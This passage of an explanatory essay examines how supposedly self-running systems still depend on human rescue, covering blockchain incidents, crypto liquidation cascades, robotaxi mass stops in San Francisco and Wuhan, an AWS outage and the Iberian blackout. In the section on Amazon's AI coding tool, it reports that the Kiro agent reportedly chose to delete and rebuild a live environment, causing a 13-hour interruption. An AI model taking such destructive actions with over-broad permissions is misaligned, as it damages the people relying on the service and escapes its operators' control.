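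In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were controlling a larger task, the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were again connected to the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the system cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) by 10–15% and electricity by about 5%, and greatly reduced manual intervention, although evaluation was still under way. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes another system, developed with Preferred Networks, in regular use on two units of a refinery in Kawasaki. One of these units has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors.

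All these reports come from companies that sell or use the technology, and they give savings rather than failure rates. They are good evidence that an AI can run a difficult part of a plant for years with conventional protection around it, but they do not show how a plant would perform without that protection or without staff.

### How reliable blockchains have been

Blockchains are the closest thing to a real test of infrastructure with nobody in charge. By the usual count, Bitcoin was down for about 15 hours in its first 16 years, in two incidents in 2010 and 2013. That is 99.99% uptime, or an average of 55 minutes of downtime a year, slightly less than the average customer in Chattanooga loses to power outages. Ethereum, which began in July 2015, kept producing blocks through all the faults described below.

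Thousands of computers keep copies of the same records, so losing any one computer hardly matters. But these two networks are the most successful of their kind, and others have been less reliable. Solana, a faster blockchain, stopped for about 17 hours in September 2021 and for about five in February 2024. Each time, the people running its computers had to coordinate a restart.

Uptime also leaves out the most dangerous faults, in which a network keeps running but does the wrong thing. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, although Bitcoin's rules limit the total to 21 million. Its pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, and other developers released a corrected program within hours. The people running the network installed it, and their computers replaced the faulty records.

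### When people stepped in

**Bitcoin's split, March 2013.** Miners, who add blocks of transactions to Bitcoin's records, were using two versions of its software. On 11 March one miner produced an unusually large block. The new version accepted it, but the old version's database couldn't process it, so the network split into two sets of records. At least one person then spent the same money once on each side.

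Developers discussed the problem in an online chat room. Most of the mining power was on the new version, but many merchants and users still had the old one, so the developers asked miners to go back. The operators of two large mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners, agreed and gave up the rewards they had earned on the new side. The old side overtook the new one about six hours after the split. Centralisation helped end the split quickly, because a few pool operators controlled a great deal of computing power and the developers could reach them at night.

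**The DAO theft, June 2016.** The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum that had raised about $150 million. Its smart contract let members withdraw their shares but sent the money before reducing their balances. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. Because the balance had not yet been reduced, the contract paid again each time. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

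A group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money to safety. The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether locked in a separate fund for several weeks, which gave developers time to propose a hard fork that would return it. A poll of ether holders favoured the fork, but the voters held only a small percentage of all ether. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most miners and other operators adopted the new software. Some refused, arguing that the contract's code was the agreement and nobody should rewrite the records. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

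**MakerDAO's auctions, March 2020.** MakerDAO lends dai, a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, to people who deposit ether worth at least 1.5 times the loan. If the ether loses too much value, a smart contract auctions it to repay the debt. The bidders are mostly programs. On 12 March, as the pandemic alarmed investors, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. So many people were trying to trade that transaction fees soared, and many bidding programs did not offer high enough fees for their bids to go through. Others won about $8.3 million worth of ether with bids of zero, which left some borrowers with nothing and MakerDAO with a shortfall of more than $5 million.

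The auctions worked as programmed, but the programmers had assumed there would always be rival bidders. Many of the bidding programs struggled for the same reason, a common-cause failure. Within days, MakerDAO's token holders voted to extend the bidding period from ten minutes to six hours. They also cut the delay on emergency changes from 24 hours to four. MakerDAO then sold new tokens to cover the shortfall. The holders could have shut the whole system down but decided against it, and they later declined to compensate the borrowers.

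**Ethereum software faults, 2025 and 2026.** Several teams write separate programs, called *clients*, for running Ethereum, so that a bug in one should not stop the network. On 2 September 2025, a bug in the Reth client stalled a small share of the network's computers. The technology chief of Paradigm, the investment firm that develops Reth, published commands for restarting them before anyone knew the cause, according to The Block's *Bug in Paradigm’s Reth client briefly disrupts multiple Ethereum nodes* (2025).

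A more serious fault followed on 4 December, shortly after an upgrade. Validators vote on which blocks are correct, and a client program called Prysm received votes that referred to an earlier part of the records. To check them, it repeatedly reconstructed old data until almost all the computers running it were overloaded. According to Coinlive's summary of the Prysm team's report, 248 blocks were missing out of 1,344, or about four and a half hours' worth. Validators lost about 382 ether in rewards, worth more than $1 million.

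People noticed the problem before any automatic system had fixed it. Prysm's *mainnet postmortems* says the team heard from users and other developers that voting participation had dropped to 75%. U.Today's *Ethereum Offline* reported that the Ethereum Foundation publicly urged operators to change their settings. Those who restarted with one altered setting recovered quickly, and the Prysm team later released a permanent fix. One automatic fallback did help. Validators usually get ready-made blocks from specialist firms, but during the fault their computers switched to building their own, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Post Fusaka issues summary*.

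Ethereum treats a block as final, and normally irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the staked ether have voted for it. With 75% voting during the fault in Prysm, one of the client programs validators run, the network was about eight percentage points above that threshold. Data Always (2025) notes in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* that the network never stopped finalising blocks, even though more than 30% were missing at the worst point. Binance published an estimate that 22.7% of validators were using Prysm before the fault. Another client, Lighthouse, ran on about half of the network's computers at the time. The same bug in Lighthouse would probably have stopped finality, and exchanges that wait for finality would have had to delay deposits.

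In May 2023, Ethereum twice failed to finalise blocks after two client programs, one of them Prysm, became overloaded processing what developers called "mostly worthless" votes. Validator participation dropped to about 30% at one point, but users hardly noticed the disruption, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*.

Running separate clients doesn't protect a blockchain from a mistake they all share. In February 2025, three clients accepted an invalid block on Holesky, a network that developers use for testing, because all three had the same wrong setting. Developers from several teams found the cause within an hour, according to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. By contrast, a corrupted database on 28 April 2026 stopped only one group of validators, which an operator ran for Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers. The operator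 restored the machines and repaid 0.98 ether in lost rewards, according to its report, *Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident*.

| Incident | Who acted | How long it took | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin split, 2013 | Developers and two mining pools | About 6 hours | None; the pools agreed voluntarily |
| The DAO theft, 2016 | Developers, then most miners and operators | 33 days | None over others; each operator chose which software to run |
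| MakerDAO auctions, 2020 | Token holders | Days to change the rules, weeks to cover the loss | Votes under the contract's own rules |
| Reth bug, 2025 | Paradigm's technology chief and operators | Restart commands came before the diagnosis | Advice only |
| Prysm bug, 2025 | The Prysm team, the Ethereum Foundation and operators | About 4.5 hours | Advice only, though operators lost income until they acted |
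| Database fault, 2026 | The operator | Until it had restored its machines | Control of its own equipment |

Only MakerDAO had a formal override. In the other cases, people relied on reputation, chat rooms and shared financial interests. This worked well when everybody wanted the same thing, as in the Prysm fault, where operators lost money for every hour they delayed. It was slower and left a permanent split when people disagreed about what was right, as over The DAO. The response to that theft took 33 days, which would have been far too long if the thief had been able to spend the money at once.

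The speed also depended on skilled people being available. An Ethereum Foundation runbook covers what they would do if validators finalised an invalid block, which would take several failures at once. It describes the answer as "far less clean" than rolling back the records. People would have to agree on which records to keep, because the software has no rule for reversing a finalised block.

### Forced sales that cause more forced sales

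MakerDAO's auctions are one example of *liquidation*, the automatic sale of a borrower's assets when they no longer safely cover the debt. Crypto exchanges do this on a much larger scale to traders who borrow to make bigger bets. Let L be the size of the bet divided by the trader's own money, and let m be the smallest share of the position's value that the exchange lets the trader's own money fall to. The exchange liquidates when the price has fallen by

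d = (1/L − m) ÷ (1 − m).

A trader with $1,000 who buys $10,000 worth of bitcoin has leverage of L = 10. If the maintenance margin m is 2%, a price fall of about 8.2% triggers a sale.

That sale lowers the price a little further, which may push the next trader over the limit. Suppose that every $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by one percentage point, and every further point triggers $60 million of new sales. Each point of decline then causes another 0.6 points, which cause another 0.36, and so on. If g stands for this ratio of 0.6, then

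total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − g).

Bad news that would lower the price by 5% on its own lowers it by 12.5%. If half the buyers withdraw, each sale may move the price twice as far, which would raise g to 1.2. The formula then no longer applies, because each round of sales is larger than the last. The price keeps falling until the borrowers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next 24 hours, cryptocurrency exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, the largest total on record at the time, according to the data company CoinGlass. Some exchanges could not sell the losing positions for enough to cover the debts, so they also closed profitable positions belonging to other traders. This protects the exchange, but some of those traders held the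 profitable positions as insurance against losses elsewhere, and they lost it during the crash.

USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued traders' collateral at its own prices, so its software liquidated people whose collateral had hardly lost value in other markets. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation. It could do so because it has an owner with money and a reputation to protect, whereas the borrowers who lost their ether in MakerDAO's auctions depended on a vote for compensation.

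Some automatic markets coped well. Aave, a lending service run by smart contracts, sold about $180 million of collateral in an hour without human intervention, according to its founder, Stani Kulechov. Designers had learned from MakerDAO's failure five years earlier.

### What stock exchanges did differently

American stock markets crashed briefly on 6 May 2010. An investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. The index recovered most of the loss within minutes.

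The futures price stopped falling after an automatic rule in the Chicago exchange's software overrode others by pausing trading for five seconds. The pause was too short for most people to make a decision, but it stopped the loop and gave buyers time to place new orders.

Exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since 1988, following the October 1987 crash, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger a halt. In June 2010 regulators approved five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these with limits on how far a share's price can move from its recent average, and lowered the thresholds for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

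On 12 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% within minutes of opening, and exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes. During the same crash, MakerDAO's contracts kept auctioning ether all day with ten-minute bidding periods, and some of it was given away because rival bidders couldn't get through. The trading halt didn't prevent losses, since the index ended the day down by 9.5%, but nobody had to give shares away for lack of rival bids.

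Trading halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in its first four trading days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule. In August 2015 nearly 1,300 separate pauses in American shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

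Similar halts would be difficult to introduce for crypto. American exchanges stop together because regulators require it, but crypto trades around the clock on exchanges all over the world. Sellers blocked on one exchange can go to another. A lending contract that stopped liquidating while prices kept falling could end up with debts that nobody would repay. Slower auctions and limits on borrowing can reduce g without halting the market.

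### What became of terra0

terra0's planned forest has not bought its own freedom. Even if the founders had started one in 2016, by their own calculation it would have been in debt until about 2049. They made smaller works instead. In 2018 they issued tokens for 100 dahlias and exhibited a bonsai tree whose smart contract collected money for its care. "Experiments with Autonomous Ecosystems", the subtitle of a 2021 essay by the group listed in Carnegie Museum of Art's *Further Resources*, describes these works fairly. People watered the plants in all these works, as they do the tree in Pittsburgh, so the idea that a plant could own itself and survive on its earnings remains untested.

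### The work behind "self-running"

Automation has removed much of the routine work from the systems that do run. Nobody in Chattanooga has to drive out to open a switch after every fault, and nobody approves each Bitcoin payment. People still maintain, redesign and rescue these systems, though customers seldom see that work. "Self-running" has mostly meant that daily operation needs few people, while a smaller number of more specialised people keep it possible.

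Downtime is a poor measure of the amount of this work. The Prysm fault lasted a few hours, but the developers who fixed it had worked on the software for years, and someone has to pay them in the years when nothing goes wrong. The amount also differs between systems. The April 2026 fault needed one operator, while reversing The DAO theft needed most of a worldwide network.

Maintenance also causes some of the failures. Bitcoin's split came from a new version of its software, and the Holesky fault and the Prysm overload both appeared soon after upgrades. This supports Buterin's wish for an Ethereum that could pass the walkaway test and be left unchanged. But upgrades keep developers in practice, and in December 2025 they had a workaround ready within hours. Developers who had not changed the software for ten years might need much longer to understand a fault, for the reasons Bainbridge gave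 in 1983. A frozen blockchain would probably fail less often, but it would still be wise to keep paying people to rehearse its repair.

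## Driverless taxi fleets that stopped all at once

Driverless taxi operators still employ people to answer requests from the cars' software, talk to passengers and collect cars that break down. A small staff can support a large fleet because few cars usually need help at the same time. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, a great many cars needed help in a single evening.

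### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

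According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The blackout caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, and staff fell behind. Cars waited for answers at intersections, sometimes in the middle, while drivers swerved around them. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

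The city's legislators held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in traffic lanes or at dark intersections because of the blackout, and that people had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

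Police and firefighters have a hotline for reaching Waymo, but the surge in requests from cars slowed responses there too. City officials said one response took almost an hour. An override existed, but the people who needed it could not get through in time. A patient whose heart has stopped has only minutes, so T_m was far longer than T_h for the most urgent calls an ambulance might be answering.

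Waymo apologised and explained that it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was now giving every car information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also gave hotline staff more training and set up a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. But its representatives would not tell the hearing how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote operator covers, or when the company would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot estimate how long the next mass stop would last.

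### A queue for human help

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how a few cautious requests can immobilise a fleet. Suppose that on a normal day the cars send 400 requests an hour and that each takes a member of staff one minute. The number of staff kept busy is

400 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 7.

A company with 15 people on duty normally has more than enough staff. In a blackout, its cars send 8,000 requests an hour, which would occupy about 133 people. If requests kept coming at that rate for an hour, the 15 on duty could clear only 900, leaving about 7,100 unanswered. Clearing that backlog would take them nearly eight more hours.

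The queue would stay shorter than that, because a car waiting for an answer sends no further requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request after every 7.5 minutes of driving. If they share 900 answers an hour, each car gets one about every 67 minutes, so it drives for 7.5 minutes and stands still for about 59. At any moment, about 890 of the cars are in working order but blocking a road or an intersection.

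Hiring more staff would help surprisingly little, since about 775 cars would still be stopped with 30 people instead of 15. If better software eliminated nine out of ten requests, the blackout would produce only 800 an hour, and the original 15 people could handle them with short waits. Waymo was therefore probably right to change the software first. The remaining danger is that the change reaches every car, so wrong information about a power cut could make the whole fleet drive too aggressively in the same place at the same time.

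### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the Chinese internet company Baidu's taxi service, had its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Estimates of how many cars stopped range from about 80 to more than 100. Some stopped in fast traffic on the city's ring roads. Police said nobody was hurt, although videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped taxis from behind.

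In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that customer service didn't answer. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

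Another passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds, and got out. A third pressed it repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). One would expect such uneven results from a help desk built to handle a few calls at a time.

Police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to "system failure". On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish the findings of its investigation, but by early September the authorities had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

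The cars most likely lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a communications failure more than to a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that a lost link to the cloud made the cars carry out their "minimal-risk strategy", which was to stop where they were. Both accounts fit the recorded message about the network, but neither is an official finding, so other operators can't check whether their own cars share the fault.

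### The freeze on permits and what followed

China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous cars in April. The freeze prevented companies from adding driverless taxis, starting tests or entering new cities, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Three government agencies told local authorities to review safety and tighten monitoring. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing fleets running. The freeze limited how many people a future failure could affect, but any improvement in cars already on the road had to come from the review.

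The freeze has at least partly ended. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the review had finished in late June and that some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By early August, people in three districts of Wuhan could order Apollo Go cars again. The service had returned mainly to suburban roads, away from the crowded centre, and some users still waited a long time without getting a car.

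On 30 July China approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, that bears on this kind of failure. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and the standard covers when and how a car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Commenting on the final draft in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, 王 (2026) adds that companies may offer remote assistance, but the car must not depend on it for driving and must bring itself to a safe stop using its own equipment if the link fails.

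That would address the presumed cause in Wuhan if the cars can get out of the traffic before they stop. Testing one car at a time could still miss the problem, because a car that stops neatly in its lane may pass the test even though a hundred cars doing the same would block a ring road.

On 25 August, China's legislature began to consider a draft revision of the road traffic law that would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences committed while automated driving is on. Meanwhile, Baidu's terms have shifted some risk to passengers since 18 August by listing network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. Other people whom a stopped taxi could harm, such as a driver who hits it from behind or a patient in a delayed ambulance, have not agreed to those terms.

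### Safe for one car, harmful for a fleet

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A blackout that darkened traffic lights | A "system failure", probably a lost link to Baidu's servers |
| Cars that stopped | More than 1,500 | About 100 |
| What the cars were missing | A quick answer from remote staff | Probably any contact with staff or servers |
| Worst reported effects | An ambulance delayed for 40 minutes; firefighters blocked at two fires | A passenger stuck for nearly two hours; collisions with stopped cars |
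| When service returned | The next day | After about four months, in some districts |
| Public explanation | The company's account and a city hearing | A preliminary statement by police |

In both cities, the cars stopped because engineers had programmed them to stop when uncertain, which is usually the safest response. The engineers wrote this rule with a single car in mind, and it is sensible in that case. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and other drivers go around it while an operator sorts out the problem in a minute or two.

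The rule works badly when the same cause affects every car. Stopped cars block the roads that recovery crews need, and the people who could release them are busy with hundreds of others. This is a common-cause failure, and it can happen even when every car follows its instructions correctly. Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts, and San Francisco's streets would have been jammed that evening even without Waymo. But a human driver can edge forward, or reverse when a fire engine arrives, without waiting for permission from an office.

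The two incidents need different remedies. More staff or fewer requests would have helped in San Francisco, where the cars could still receive answers. Neither would have done much in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection. In that case, a car must be able to reach the roadside on its own, and police at the scene need a way to move it by hand. San Francisco officials told the hearing that moving disabled cars was not the city's job and took firefighters away from emergencies, and Waymo accepted the point. The company then has to pay for enough crews to move the cars, including crews needed only a few days a year.

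### Fewer crashes on ordinary days

Although these fleets have stopped all at once, there is good evidence that driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, although the margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar result in liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to produce about 78 and 26.

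Waymo took part in both studies, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason, and American companies must report such crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes the data. A more serious limit is that the mileage in the Kusano study ended in January 2025, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The results also do not carry over to other companies. Baidu reports that its cars have driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel, but that figure does not show how often they crashed.

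If human drivers had 20 serious-injury crashes over the distance a fleet covers in a year, an 85% reduction would prevent 17 of them. If a mass stop happened every second year, each one would have to cause 34 equally serious injuries to cancel that benefit. The reported harm from the stops in San Francisco and Wuhan was far smaller. On present evidence, replacing human taxi drivers with these cars probably makes a city's streets safer overall, even with occasional mass stops.

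There are two reasons to be less confident about the future. Crash records leave out deaths caused by late ambulances, and mass stops are most likely during blackouts, floods and earthquakes, when more people need ambulances. The harm from mass stops may also grow faster than the fleet. Twice as many driverless cars should prevent roughly twice as many crashes, but traffic that can get around a few stopped cars will be blocked by hundreds on the same streets. A good record with a thousand cars is therefore weak evidence of how a city would cope if most of its traffic were driverless.

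### More stops, and orders to stop

Waymo kept expanding in 2026 and had more trouble in San Francisco. On 4 July, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This time a crowd and a long wait were enough to cause the problem, without a blackout or software failure. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state what could be done.

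Since July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed emergency officials to order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company must send the order to its cars within two minutes. Few rules about automation set a time limit for overrides, but this one covers only sending the order. A car boxed in by traffic will take longer to leave, and a car that has lost its connection will not receive the order.

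California has also used its power over permits to restrict driverless taxis. In May, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it operates. The company says the November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

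In these incidents the cars kept going when they should have stopped, the reverse of what happened in the blackout. Both kinds of error come from software that the whole fleet shares, so one mistake can raise doubts about the safety of thousands of cars. Sharing also makes the remedy quick, because the company can take every car off the freeways with a single decision, but this requires a company to be in charge. The self-owning taxis of Nature 2.0 would have no permit holder for the state to restrain, no hotline for firefighters and no crew to collect the cars, unless their designers arranged for each of these in advance.

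Waymo has recently begun to withdraw its cars before they get stuck. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November, several cars could not get through the water and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company said it had reduced its fleet as the storm approached, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m., after the rain had arrived. Five days later it paused rides in the Bay Area ahead of another storm (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

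Pausing a fleet early is the easiest way to protect everyone else on the road, and it inconveniences passengers little while they have other ways to travel. Wuhan's passengers didn't depend on Apollo Go and managed without it for four months, although a 10-kilometre ride that had cost them 4 to 16 yuan with the service cost perhaps 18 to 30 yuan by taxi. If driverless fleets put most human taxi drivers out of business, a pause before a storm could strand people without cars who need to reach a hospital or get out of a flooded district.

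## Large power, cloud and software failures and recovery by hand

Wuhan could manage without driverless taxis for months, but no city could manage that long without electricity or hospital computers. Recovery times for such systems vary widely. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand within about six hours of a cyberattack in 2015, while Delta Air Lines took five days to recover from one faulty file in 2024. Official investigations and operators' reports explain much of the difference.

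### An empty address at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of its Northern Virginia data centres lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services also use. The database was intact, but its address had disappeared from the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find one another. Software keeps DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date because they change constantly as machines fail or Amazon adds new ones.

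AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of this software interfered with each other:

1. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations and put the plans into effect.
2. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
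3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address, then began a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. This left the address record empty.
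6. With the active plan missing, none of the Enactors could apply another one. Engineers had to correct the record by hand.

Engineers call this kind of bug a *race condition* because the result depends on the order in which the processes act. Amazon runs three Enactors so that updates continue if one fails, but this fault could happen only because there was more than one. It illustrates Perrow's complaint that backup devices create new ways to fail.

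Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. They first had to get some of their own tools working again. Customers couldn't report problems through the support site, which had moved to another region as designed but then received bad account data and locked legitimate users out.

The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, so repairing the original fault took only 18% of the total time, and the rest was spent dealing with its after-effects. AWS's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the failure the leases gradually expired, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on servers without one. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once.

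If the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes, it can clear a queue of 5,000. In a queue of 50,000, most attempts expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, so the software may keep working without shortening it. Something like this happened at AWS, which had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 a.m. began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines. By 5:28 a.m., every server had a lease.

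That exposed a backlog in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Another automatic system tested machines before their connections were ready, marked healthy ones as failed, and removed them from service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers stopped it from moving traffic away automatically, and the healthy machines returned to service.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, though changes took longer to reach the copies. Firms that needed to start new machines in Virginia had to wait. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

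### Amazon's AI coding tool

AWS's explanation of the October failure does not involve an AI tool. The suspicion that AI was breaking Amazon's cloud comes mainly from a different incident, in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. The agent reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving an AI tool.

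Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any other tool or a manual command could have done the same damage. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to analyse their bills, in one region in mainland China. It denied that the second incident had affected AWS. It then required a second person to review access to live systems.

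The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action after a person has given it too much power to act. People also delete things by mistake, as Amazon rightly says, but an agent may do so faster and for reasons its user didn't anticipate, which makes excessive permissions more dangerous. Even by the newspaper's account, the incident was a small failure of a billing tool, so it is weak evidence that AI makes cloud services less reliable overall.

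### A peninsula without power

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, after a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including power swings across the grid, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that disconnected.

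This blackout spread through voltage that was too high, whereas most large blackouts begin with too little power or with overloaded lines. Operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, which does no useful work for customers. Power stations lower the voltage by absorbing it and raise the voltage by supplying it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If their output fell quickly, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

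The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth between distant parts of the grid. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but these steps also raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32, generators started to disconnect. Equipment near Granada tripped, then solar plants near Badajoz, then plants in several other provinces. Spain lost more than 2,000 megawatts in about 20 seconds.
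3. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants.
4. With too little generation left, the grid's frequency fell. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the rest, but lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltage, so this did nothing for the original problem.
5. Protective devices disconnected the lines to France, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

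Every disconnection protected a piece of equipment, but some equipment may have disconnected too readily. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news article, says that small solar installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the main grid is within its limits. It adds that manufacturers' data showed many of them tripping that day.

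The blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but the government rejected them (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's findings suggest that how the plants controlled voltage mattered more than their energy source. The findings also give little support for reducing automation. No operator could have stopped the failure by hand in its last 20 seconds, but plants that adjusted automatically to the voltage might have kept it from reaching that point.

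Operators had to restart the grid themselves. A large power station needs electricity for its own pumps and controls before it can produce any, so operators begin with plants that can start without outside power, which is called a *black start*. These are usually hydroelectric plants, which need little more than batteries and falling water. Operators energise a line from such a plant to the next station, connect a block of customers, wait for the frequency to settle, and repeat. If they add too many customers at once, the small system collapses and they have to start again. They then connect the separate areas they have restored. According to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU energy regulator ACER, hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco helped restore the supply.

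Digital Substation gives restoration times of 16 hours for Spain and 12 for Portugal. The averages are

Spain: 25,638 ÷ 16 ≈ 1,600 megawatts an hour

Portugal: 5,900 ÷ 12 ≈ 490 megawatts an hour.

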